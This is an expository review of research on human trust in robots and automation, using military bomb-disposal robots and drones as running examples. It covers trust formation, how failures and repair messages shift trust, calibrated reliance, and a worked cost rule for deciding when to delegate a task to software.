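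Mayer and colleagues expected a person's general willingness to trust to matter most before that person knows anything about the other party. Lee and See cite evidence that trusting people are not necessarily careless. In a 1993 experiment, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire meant to identify those likely to be complacent about automation. When the machine's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers detected 53.4 percent of its failures and the low scorers 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using. An army that kept technology enthusiasts away from its robots might be excluding its best monitors.

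Trust also differs between groups. Lee and See describe a study in which pilots, who work with automation every day, trusted and relied on it more than students did. National differences also complicate matters for allied forces that share equipment. In a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents, the Americans were generally more trusting of other people, and Lee and See warn that findings about automation may not carry over from one culture to another. The field in which people use a machine could also matter. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, expected it to, partly because of Hoff and Bashir's framework, and noted that earlier studies had not compared trust across fields within a single experiment. This gap matters for anyone who wants to apply the research to bomb disposal, because much of what researchers know about trust in automation comes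 from simulated factories.

Danger is the most important part of the situation. Lewis and colleagues report that people who have lost trust in automation take longer to use it again when the risk is high. A 2017 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that American troops who coordinate air strikes with ground forces preferred aircraft with a pilot aboard when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Drone operators in particular disputed the findings. If the findings are right, the same person can trust a drone for reconnaissance but not trust it during an ambush.

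Anderson and Mun's interviews with US bomb-disposal technicians offer evidence on learned trust. The technicians said they needed hands-on experience before they would trust a technology, but they gave as much weight to its reputation within the team. They liked simple machines with only the features the mission required, and they rejected new systems in favour of older ones they trusted. The interviews were exploratory, and Anderson and Mun used them to choose hypotheses for later experiments. Still, they suggest that the lists of robot attributes omit the influence of colleagues, since a technician's opinion of a robot may come largely from a teammate who used it last year with an earlier version of the software.

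### How much each factor weighs

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled earlier results in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* to try to find out which factors matter most. They found 29 empirical studies from 1996 to 2010 but could use only some of them. Ten papers supplied 69 correlations between trust and another factor, and eleven supplied 47 results from experiments that varied a factor and measured the change in trust. They excluded studies of software that only gives advice, since a robot moves around and can act at a distance.

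Across all factors, the average correlation with trust was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the experiments, the average difference in trust between conditions was 0.71 standard deviations, a medium to large effect by convention. The correlations by category were as follows.

| Factor | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Robot, all factors | 0.24 |
| Robot performance, such as reliability and false alarms | 0.34 |
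| Environment, such as the task and the team | 0.11 |
| Human, such as expertise and personality | 0.09 |

The margin of error included zero for both human and environmental factors. Hancock and colleagues concluded from the correlations and experiments together that the robot, especially its performance, mattered most to trust. They concluded that the environment had a moderate role and found little evidence that human factors had an effect.

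This agrees with Muir's finding about competence, but performance still leaves much of the variation in trust unexplained. A correlation of 0.34 means that two measures share about 12 percent of their variation (the correlation squared). The figures are also not enough to conclude that operators are interchangeable, because an average over traits as different as personality and expertise could hide one that matters a great deal. Hancock and colleagues warned that their results came from a limited number of studies and might change, and Lewis and colleagues note that most experiments on trust in automation have concentrated on the machine. Rezaei Khavas nevertheless repeats the ranking as fact ten years later, with human factors having the least effect.

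Hancock and colleagues counted only studies that measured trust, so their weak result for human factors is compatible with the strong effect of self-confidence on reliance. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, a second meta-analysis by researchers at the University of Central Florida, where Hancock works, set out to expand the first.

### What senior officers say they would trust

Few of these studies involved people who decide whether an army adopts a machine. Lushenko surveyed some of them in October 2023, when he asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about a series of imaginary weapons and other systems. The US military will draw its generals and admirals from the officers these colleges train.

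He used a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers also use to find out which features of a product people care about. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong opponent. Every scenario specified nine attributes, and a computer chose the details of each at random:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
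- the purpose
- the precision
- the degree of autonomy
- the number of civilian deaths
- the number of friendly soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission
- the regulation in force
- which other country used the technology

The officer then rated his or her trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the details varied independently, he could isolate the effect of one detail by averaging over the others.

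Precision clearly affected trust. Mean trust was 0.70 at maximum precision, 0.62 at the middle level and 0.59 at the lowest, which he called moderate. On the original scale, it fell from about 3.8 at maximum precision to 3.4 at the lowest. Officers also trusted systems more for collecting intelligence (0.68) and protecting troops (0.66) than for carrying out strikes.

The officers placed the most trust in systems that share control with a person (a mean of 0.68) and the least in fully autonomous ones (0.59). Manually operated systems came in between, so the officers did not simply want as much human control as possible. Full autonomy lowered trust most when the system carried out strikes, and one officer wanted better than 95 percent accuracy from any strike system with no human to hold accountable.

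Civilian deaths affected trust more than any other factor. Mean trust fell by 0.31 between the fewest deaths and the most, nearly three times the effect of precision, to 0.47, just on the distrustful side of neutral. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1. Lushenko emphasises that the regulation was international, but mean trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The officers seem to have wanted the technology to be regulated, whoever did it. Neither the platform nor learning that China or Russia had the same system made a difference.

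Some of these attributes, such as precision and contribution to the mission, fit the component models well because they describe performance. Regulation is harder to place because a law doesn't change the machine itself. It may reassure officers that other people will use the machine properly, or protect them from blame when something goes wrong. The survey did not cover process, since none of its nine attributes concerned how well the officers could understand the system.

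The sample was small. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko reported nearly one hundred usable responses, which gave more than 800 ratings because each officer rated several scenarios. He called this a convenience sample, meaning that he surveyed the people he could reach, and said it did not represent the US military or even the Army and Navy. The 2026 paper calls it representative of senior officers at the two colleges, a narrower claim. Having many ratings per officer makes the averages more precise but does not make the sample more representative. Age or rank may also affect trust. When Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets a month later, they were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly if these contributed a lot to the mission.

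The paper is also about AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war, but the officers surveyed read about a technology that an army uses in battle. The Modern War Institute article presents the same survey as a study of trust on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that the findings probably apply at both levels, because senior officers have to connect battlefield operations with strategy, and a study of British officers found broadly similar concerns. But he also cites research in which military personnel distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. He suggests that anyone who disagrees could repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. Until someone does, his results are better evidence about armed drones and robots than about software that advises a president.

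The scenarios also told officers the outcomes, whereas trust is supposed to be an attitude to an uncertain future. An officer who reads that a system has killed a thousand or more civilians no longer has to wonder what it will do, so the ratings for casualties probably measure approval as much as trust. This is less of a problem for the ratings for precision and autonomy, because those are features of the system rather than outcomes.

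### Feeling and attachment

Lee and See think that weighing evidence, as the technician has done so far, is only part of trust, and that trust is ultimately an emotional response. They say people sometimes reason about a machine and sometimes judge it by its type or reputation, but feeling influences both processes more than the reverse. They cite a well-known gambling experiment in which healthy players began to sweat slightly when considering risky choices, and to avoid them, before they could say the choices were risky. Patients with damage to a particular part of the frontal lobes showed no such response and played badly, although they could still reason. A technician may likewise hesitate to press the lift button because the motor sounds wrong, before she has worked out what is different.

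Remote control removes many such cues. Lee and See quote a boiler operator whom Shoshana Zuboff interviewed after his job had moved to a computerised control room. He used to judge the boiler by its noise and the colour of the fire, and said, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells". A robot's operator several hundred metres away has a camera picture and perhaps no sound.

However, Lewis and colleagues suggest that thinking may play a larger part than feeling in people's judgements of automation. The Eurocontrol review also found signs that air traffic controllers do not think in terms of "trusting" their equipment, which they see as either working or not. Reports on the British trials of the aircraft-proximity alarm never used the word "trust". But people can have feelings about a tool without calling them trust, and bomb-disposal teams have shown very strong feelings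 about their robots.

Hancock and colleagues retell the story of one such team, which named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the American medal for troops wounded or killed by the enemy. They cite this as an example of how easily trust can develop under stress. They contrast Sgt. Talon with SWORD, an armed ground robot that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007. By their account, soldiers never used SWORD in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

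Sgt. Talon's crew probably trusted it, since they honoured it for its excellent work on bombs. But the medals are better evidence of attachment than of trust. A Purple Heart is awarded for being hurt, and a robot can be blown up because it performed badly. The crew's attachment to the robot is also not one of the elements of trust, because benevolence, as Mayer and colleagues used the term, is the other party's attachment to the truster, and Sgt. Talon had none to its crew.

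The two attitudes could also lead to different decisions. A technician who trusts a robot has a reason to send it towards the bomb, but if she is fond of it, she also has a reason to hold it back, and might go herself or waste time looking for another way. Fondness could also lead her to forgive an old robot for faults that she would not tolerate in a new one. Replacing the robot would help tell the attitudes apart. If the army gave the crew an identical robot with the same software and test record, they would have nearly as much reason to trust it, but their fondness for Sgt. Talon might not carry over. The technicians who told Anderson and Mun that they preferred their older systems may have been relying on years of experience with them or may simply have liked them. An army trying to introduce a better robot would need to know which, because test results might change the minds of the first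 group but would do little to persuade the second.

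## How trust changes with experience

A bomb-disposal crew forms an opinion of a replacement robot before anyone switches it on, based on a briefing and probably on what other crews have said. The first few jobs can change that opinion a lot, and later ones usually change it less. Researchers have studied this process mostly with simulated factories, computer games and puzzles, where a failure costs participants a few dollars at most. Their results are more reliable for the pattern of change than for predicting how far a crew's trust would fall after a robot nearly killed one of them.

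### First impressions

People often know what a machine is for before they know how well it works. Lee and See report that when Muir and Moray gave operators a written description of the automation in a simulated plant, the operators began with a lot of trust in its purpose. Muir and Moray concluded that trust in machines starts as faith, followed by dependability and then predictability, the opposite of the order proposed for couples. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Lee and See doubt that trust develops in a fixed order. They think it grows from whatever information is available, which could explain why the two experiments disagree but would also be compatible with almost any result.

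Early experience with a system has a lasting effect on trust. Lee and See describe research by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which people who first used a system when it was unreliable still trusted and used it less after it improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then fell. Raising expectations too high is also risky, because people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it once they see it make mistakes.

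A small initial difference in trust between two technicians can grow. Suppose one is slightly more willing to let the robot's software control the arm. She uses it on ten jobs, sees ten good lifts and trusts it more. Her colleague works the arm by hand on his ten jobs and learns nothing about the software. Lee and See suggest that this kind of feedback may explain the large differences researchers find between individuals.

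### Faults in a simulated factory

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray ran the classic experiments on how trust changes. Volunteers operated a simulated pasteurisation plant, either by hand or with automatic controllers, and rated their trust as the plant developed faults. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four such experiments. In the first, both temporary and continuous faults affected trust gradually, over several trials.

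According to Lee and See, a first-order differential equation describes how trust changes. Trust moves towards its new level at a rate proportional to the remaining distance, so it changes most at first and then by less and less. For example, if a fault would eventually lower trust by 40 points, and each trial produced half of the remaining drop, trust would fall by 20 points, then 10, then 5.

After a temporary fault ended, trust recovered just as gradually, but not completely, possibly because operators who had taken over a pump by hand could no longer see how well the automatic controller would have run it. With a permanent fault, trust fell until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it, as a bomb-disposal crew might with a robot arm that always drifts left.

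The later experiments connected trust with use. The equation that predicted most of the variation in operators' reliance also included their self-confidence and their personal bias for or against automation, so the result can't be attributed to trust alone. In the fourth experiment, Lee found that operators checked controllers more often when they distrusted them. This could sustain distrust, because someone who watches a machine closely will notice faults that a trusting operator may miss.

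### Why failures outweigh successes

Arithmetic explains part of the imbalance. Suppose a technician has seen a robot succeed in nine of ten lifts and uses that proportion to predict the next one. Another success raises her estimate from 90 percent to about 91, while a failure lowers it to about 82. The failure changes her estimate more because she already expected a success, even though she gives every lift the same weight.

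Lee and See report that trust tends to reflect an automated system's worst behaviour, and that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant one. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, found something similar with a physical robot. Each of their 54 participants assembled six tangram puzzles with a robot programmed to fail on three of them. In each failure, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to close its gripper around a piece. Trust fell less when participants saw the same failure three times than when they saw all three kinds.

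Errors on tasks that look easy may be especially damaging to trust, because a person who sees a robot fail at something a child could do may doubt that it can do anything harder. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence. In the study, 326 people watched videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, they bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

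| What the robot did in the first video | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze, then returned to its resting position | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable flask in the trash | +0.19 |

Confidence fell most when the robot failed to grip a bottle, which almost anyone could pick up. However, Violette and colleagues did not compare an easy task with a hard one, and the evidence that the kinds of failure differed in their effects was weak once they had corrected for testing several hypotheses. Successful runs restored confidence after every kind of failure, though participants had little at stake.

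The flask mistake is the most worrying for military use, because 42 percent of the participants who saw it took it for a success. People lower their trust only after failures they notice. An operator might therefore trust a drone that flies smoothly to the wrong target more than one that fails to take off.

### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned these patterns into a formula. They treat a person's trust after each task as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves that spread probability over that range. Two quantities, a and b, determine the shape of the curve. Roughly speaking, a is the person's accumulated good experience with the machine and b is the bad. Their starting values represent what the person thought beforehand. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

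trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. These amounts differ from person to person, but for most people in the data, a failure added more to b than a success added to a.

In an invented example, a technician starts with a = 4 and b = 1. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 3 to b.

| Event | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
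| Start | 4 | 1 | .80 |
| Five successes | 9 | 1 | .90 |
| One failure | 9 | 4 | .69 |
| 27 further successes | 36 | 4 | .90 |
| Another failure | 36 | 7 | .84 |

The first failure more than cancels the five successes, and she needs 27 more successes to return to .90. The second failure lowers her trust much less because she has more experience with the robot by then. If the robot succeeds 90 percent of the time, her trust will eventually settle near 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 3), or .75, wherever it started, which may or may not be the right amount of trust in such a robot.

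Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' threat detection was 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions had an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo, which normally also uses people's interventions to infer their trust.

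The comparison probably favours the new model, because Guo and Yang removed the behavioural information from the older ones so that all three relied on the drones' performance. The new model also used participants' ratings from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that. When participants gave a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085. Researchers cannot easily settle which model is best. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) found that researchers had built most such models for one type of robot or interaction and had no common scale for comparing their accuracy.

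The formula did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang called the people it fit "Bayesian decision makers", after the statistical rule for updating beliefs with evidence. The trust of "oscillators" swung up and down, while "disbelievers" stayed distrustful, including four participants who almost always reported very low trust. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports the same three groups in a later experiment. The disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others and had lower expectations of the robot. Good performance alone may not be enough to gain such people's trust.

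The model also doesn't account for the cause or severity of a failure. A failure adds 3 to the technician's b whether she drove the robot into a ditch or its software didn't carry out her command, though only the second is a reason to doubt the software. A dropped bag adds as much as an explosion. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the robot's ability never changes and that people learn immediately whether each task succeeded. But a software update can change a robot's ability, and sometimes nobody can inspect the site of a drone strike until the next day.

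The order of events makes no difference in the model either, so ten successes followed by three failures produce the same trust as three failures followed by ten successes. This is hard to reconcile with Fox and Boehm-Davis's finding that people continue to distrust a system that started badly.

### A simulation of whole teams

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) modelled teams instead of individuals. In this kind of simulation, a programmer gives each simulated person and robot a set of rules and lets them interact. Kalluri's simulated people had trust levels from 0 to 100, and each failure affected their trust 1.5 times as much as a success.

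The benchmarks came from *Evolving Trust in Robots*, the second meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues. For each of eight factors, Kalluri compared the simulated correlation with trust to the published one. Four fell within the published margins of error: reliability (0.59, against 0.60 in the meta-analysis), transparency, communication and a person's general tendency to trust. The other four, which fell outside those margins, were the robot's warmth, the person's expertise, the person's length of experience with robots and the amount of collaboration. The factors had roughly the same order of importance in the simulation as in the meta-analysis, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

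This is a weaker test than it sounds. The eight factors share only five published correlations. For instance, Kalluri used the same figure for transparency, warmth and communication. Kalluri also used the meta-analysis to set some of the simulation's parameters, so some of the agreement between the two results from that choice.

The simulation missed another benchmark. Kalluri expected total losses of trust to be about 1.5 times total gains, but the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.55 across five scenarios. Kalluri explains that trust can grow overall, even if each failure lowers it more than each success raises it, as long as failures are rare and repair continues. The Beta model also shows this, but rare failures cannot explain the scenario with the worst robots, where teams failed at two-thirds of their tasks and still gained more trust than they lost. The simulated robots could also raise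 trust by communicating, which may explain the net gain.

In the same scenario, average trust rose by 18 points, from 20 to 38, in teams whose robots were 90 percent reliable, and by only 3 points, from 70 to 73, in teams whose robots were 40 percent reliable. Trust rose more with the more reliable robots, as it should, but about 33 simulated hours of work were not enough to overcome the simulated people's first impressions. Kalluri draws a warning about overtrust from the final scores, which still reflected those impressions.

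### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

Designers can program a robot to respond to its failures in ways that might restore trust. Researchers call this trust repair and usually study four kinds. A robot that has dropped a bag might apologise, explain that its gripper slipped, deny that it was at fault, or promise to do better. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) suggests that apologies work by encouraging forgiveness and explanations work by informing people, but notes that experiments have had mixed results.

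Denying fault is generally a poor way for a robot to repair trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which apologies that accepted blame worked better than denials, and denials were sometimes worse than no response. Blaming an outside cause can work, however. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then gave one of several explanations. Blaming outside causes repaired trust best, and admitting to a lack of integrity worked worst. An outside cause, such as a blocked corridor, may give people a reason to expect normal service once the cause is gone, which a bare denial does not. Unfortunately, a false excuse might repair trust just as well as a true one.

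A robot's promise to improve is a riskier response to failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment by Karli and others in which a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. In another experiment, by Nesset and others, trust fell further when a robot made a promise and then failed again than when it had not responded to the first failure.

Every kind of trust repair works less well when it is repeated. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested all four kinds over a series of failures, and the University of Michigan reports that none fully restored trust after three failures. Esterwood warned designers to make sure a robot has mastered a new task before it tries to win back someone's trust. Even a robot that has improved may not get the chance to show it, because people may already be working around it.

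In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, some robots carried on after a failure as if nothing had happened. Others apologised and either said that something might have gone wrong or described exactly what had. Participants rated both kinds of apologetic robot higher than those that carried on, particularly after misplaced pieces and failed grips. The robots that described those two errors also corrected them, so their higher ratings may be due more to the correction than to what they said. But the vague apology also raised ratings, even though no correction came with it.

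A robot's messages can also lead people to trust it more or less than its performance justifies. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) reports on an online search-and-rescue game in which participants decided after each of ten rounds whether to accept a robot's results, before they could see its score. In one version, the robot lost points in every round, but when it began to apologise and promise improvement after the third, the number of participants who accepted its results rose from 10 to 18. In another, the robot gained points in every round but warned that it would be inaccurate, and acceptance fell from 23 to 13. The messages led people to make worse decisions in both versions, although participants were ignoring them within two rounds. These were small preliminary surveys.

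### Whether distrust spreads

If one robot drops a bag, its crew will not necessarily start to doubt the others. In the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Muir and Moray found that distrust did spread between functions of the same component.

People also distinguish between mobile robots. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), participants worked with a red robot and a blue one. When one stopped responding, they most often tried calling the other. Some trusted the first robot again after it came back, but one participant would return only to "half trust" because it might cut out again.

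Distrust can also pass from person to person. In *TIP*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) had 15 pairs of people look for threats with two simulated drones, one 90 percent accurate and the other 60 percent. In each session, each participant worked with one drone and then told their partner how much they trusted it. The researchers extended the Beta model so that a partner's opinion also changes a person's trust. The change is larger when the two disagree more about the drone and when the person trusts the partner more.

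Including these opinions reduced the model's typical error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the better drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the worse one. Some improvement was almost inevitable, because the larger model had two extra parameters for each person and drone, and Guo and colleagues tested it on the same ratings they had used to fit it. Still, the result is consistent with what bomb-disposal technicians told Anderson and Mun, which was that a robot's reputation within the team is important.

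Drone swarms are different because a failure itself can spread. Each drone may adjust its course to match its neighbours, so one faulty drone can pull the others away from the target. In *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), people's trust in a swarm rose from 2 to 4 out of 5 when the control software limited the faulty drone's influence. *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020) found that distrust of a whole swarm built up over successive tasks as errors accumulated. In these cases people had good reason to distrust the whole swarm, because the fault had affected how all of it flew.

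Robots that work separately can still share a fault if they run the same software. Suppose a unit has six identical bomb-disposal robots and one drops a bag. If its gripper was worn, the crew has little reason to doubt the other five, but if the software misjudged the weight of a wet bag, the others will probably drop wet bags too. The crew cannot tell the cause by watching the bag fall. The other robots' clean records don't rule out a software fault, because those robots may never have lifted a wet bag.

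## Calibrated trust and the decision to delegate

When one of six identical robots drops a wet bag, its crew has to decide how far to depend on the other five before anyone has found the cause. Leaving all five in the truck may mean that somebody has to walk to the next bomb, but using them as before risks another dropped bag. Most researchers would tell the crew to aim for calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what a machine can do in the task and conditions at hand. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues write that trust in robots needs to be calibrated "rather than maximized". An army that has recently bought many robots may be reluctant to follow this advice, because in some conditions it means persuading soldiers to use them less.

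*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of calibrated trust to a model that Muir published in 1987. The review also found that researchers still disagree about which human response should match which property of the system. In 1994 Bauhs and Cooke compared people's reliance on a system with its reliability, while Lee and Moray compared people's trust with the machine's capability. The choice affects the results. Bauhs and Cooke found that giving people information about a system made their confidence in it more accurate but hardly made them more willing to take its advice. The information improved the calibration of their trust but not of their reliance.

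### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See distinguish three ways trust can match, or fail to match, a machine's capabilities. Suppose software labels the vehicles a drone films as hostile or harmless, and the drone's operator expresses her trust as the percentage of labels she expects to be right.

*Calibration* is how closely a user's trust matches the software's capability. If the software is right 81 percent of the time and she expects that, her trust is well calibrated. If she expects 95 percent, she overtrusts it, and if she expects 60 percent, she undertrusts it.

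*Resolution* is how finely an operator's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the software is right 98 percent of the time by day, 85 percent at dusk and 60 percent at night. An operator with poor resolution might expect 84, 81 and 78 percent. If she flies equally often in all three conditions, her average expectation matches the software's average accuracy, but she underestimates it by 14 points by day and overestimates it by 18 at night. Lee and See report that some people's trust changes a great deal with a machine's capability, while other people's hardly changes.

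*Specificity* is how closely her trust is tied to a particular part of the machine and a particular time. With high functional specificity, she may trust the drone to hold its course but not to recognise a rocket launcher. With low functional specificity, she just thinks of it as a good drone. Temporal specificity is how quickly her trust follows changes in what the drone can do. She may know that smoke ruins its pictures but still fail to notice that smoke has drifted across the road.

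Trust sometimes needs to be calibrated more finely than function by function. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes an experiment with an aid that helped people tell friendly soldiers from enemies. The aid was always right when it identified a soldier as friendly, but when it answered "unknown", the soldier could be friendly, hostile or neutral. Anyone who trusted both answers equally therefore trusted at least one of them too much or too little.

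### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for how people treat automation. *Use* is voluntarily switching it on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. *Abuse* is committed by designers and managers rather than operators, when they automate a function or introduce automation without due regard for the effect on the people who will work with it.

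For example, an army might buy drones that fly themselves and then assign twelve of them to each operator, because flying no longer takes up her time. Her new job is to watch twelve screens for rare failures, which nobody chose as a job but which was left over once flying was automated. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse of this kind can cause both misuse and disuse. She may stop checking the screens, or she may ground eight of the drones so that she can watch the other four properly. An investigator who looked only at her behaviour would blame her in either case.

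Lee and See suggest that overtrust may lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but neither link always holds. A soldier ordered to follow a mine-clearing robot may rely on it far too much while trusting it very little. An operator can also overtrust a machine and still be right to use it, if the alternative is worse. To tell whether overtrust does any harm, she has to compare the machine with whoever would do the job instead.

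### When to hand over a task

Suppose the operator can find out whether a vehicle is hostile either by accepting the software's label or by sending a scout to look from a ridge. The scout takes longer, and someone may shoot at him. The numbers in this example and its later versions are illustrative.

Let h be the probability that the scout labels a vehicle correctly, and m the probability that the software does. A wrong label costs c, in arbitrary units. Using the scout costs an extra d per vehicle for the delay and the danger to him, whether or not he is right. The expected cost of each option is:

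scout: (1 − h)c + d

software: (1 − m)c

She should delegate to the software when it costs less:

(1 − m)c < (1 − h)c + d

Subtracting c from both sides leaves −mc < −hc + d. Dividing by −c, which reverses the inequality, gives the rule:

m > h − d/c

If the scout is right 90 percent of the time, and the penalty is 100 for a wrong label and 2 for using him, the threshold is .90 − 2/100, or .88. The software can therefore be slightly less accurate than the scout and still be the better choice. The table shows what happens when the operator misjudges the software.

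| Accuracy she believes | True accuracy | Her choice | Expected cost | Cost of the better choice | Loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | .80 | Software | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| .80 | .95 | Scout | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| .99 | .89 | Software | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| .60 | .80 | Scout | 12 | 12 | 0 |

She loses nothing by misjudging the software as long as her belief and the truth lie on the same side of the threshold. When they lie on opposite sides, she loses c times the distance between the truth and the threshold, so 100 × (.88 − .80) gives the 8 in the top row. This loss does not depend on the size of her error. If she believes .99 and the truth is .87, she is wrong by twelve points but loses only 1 per task.

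Calibration still matters because the threshold moves, and a rough idea of whether the software is good enough may not hold when it does. Suppose the enemy begins shelling the ridge, and the penalty for using the scout rises from 2 to 20. The threshold falls to .70. The operator in the bottom row, who believes .60 when the truth is .80, now loses 10 per task by sending a man under fire when the software would be the better choice. Her mistake made no difference before the shelling. An operator with an accurate estimate can cope with changes in the stakes that nobody foresaw.

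Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule of the same form for people paid to make decisions with an AI's advice. In their version, c is the reward for a correct answer plus the penalty for a wrong one, and d is the effort of working out the answer. Under this rule, even a fully informed and rational person will sometimes follow an AI that is less accurate than she is, which they call overreliance. Whether "overreliance" is the right word depends on who bears d. A commander should count the danger to the scout in d, but he has no reason to count the operator's reluctance to wake him, although she may.

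To test whether pay could reduce over-reliance, Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to identify distorted images with an AI's help. Some earned a bonus for solving an image themselves only when the AI had low confidence. They over-relied on the AI less than people without a bonus, and performed better. A fixed bonus for every image worked badly because people pursued the bonus instead of the right answer. Armies rarely pay operators for each image they label, but praising operators for speed also creates an incentive.

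### Why an accurate average is not enough

Now suppose the software's accuracy varies with visibility. In this illustrative case, it is right 98 percent of the time in clear air, where three quarters of the vehicles are, and 70 percent of the time in smoke, where the rest are. Its average accuracy is .75 × .98 + .25 × .70, or 91 percent. The scout has a thermal sight and is right 90 percent of the time in both conditions.

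| Who labels the vehicles | Right overall | Expected cost per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The scout, always | 90% | 12 |
| The software, always | 91% | 9 |
| The software in clear air and the scout in smoke | 96% | 4.5 |

An operator who knows only the software's average accuracy, 91 percent, delegates everything because that is above the threshold of 88 percent. In 1,000 vehicles she gets 90 wrong labels, 75 of them in smoke. An operator who also knows that the software is less accurate in smoke gets 40 wrong labels and halves the expected loss. The first operator's trust is perfectly calibrated to the software as a whole, but it lacks resolution because it does not distinguish vehicles in smoke from the rest.

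An operator can use the software the right amount and still delegate the wrong vehicles. The better operator delegates three quarters of them. If the other one also delegated three quarters but picked them at random, she would still be right only about 91 percent of the time. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme case. If an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their combined accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3 percent, if they override only correct answers, to 100 percent, if they override only its errors.

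Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, used this distinction to score how well people rely on AI. They look only at cases where the person and the AI would give different answers, because following the AI changes nothing in the others. They then compare the person's score with the score a perfectly rational person would get with the same information. The gap between the two is made up of *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The operator who picks vehicles at random has no reliance loss but a large discrimination loss.

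Guo and colleagues criticize the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following an AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. By that definition, an operator who accepts a label in clear air and hits one of the 2 percent of errors has over-relied, although she made the best choice available. The definition also leads to contradictory conclusions. Teams of people and AIs often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should have followed it more. But when researchers count the mistakes, most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues avoid this contradiction by measuring how much each kind of error reduces the payoff. If the operator and the AI are equally likely to be right, her choice of which to follow hardly affects the payoff.

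In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and favored a definition closer to the usual one. They want researchers to check whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. That is hard for an operator who sees a box around a vehicle but doesn't know why the software drew it. Raees and Papangelis also warn that a trust score, high or low, does not show whether someone relied on a machine in the right cases.

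### Rare targets and false alarms

The simple rule treats all wrong labels alike. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares a person with a machine more fully. It separates missed failures from false alarms and weighs each outcome by its harm or benefit. It also includes the probability that there is anything to detect, which can change the decision.

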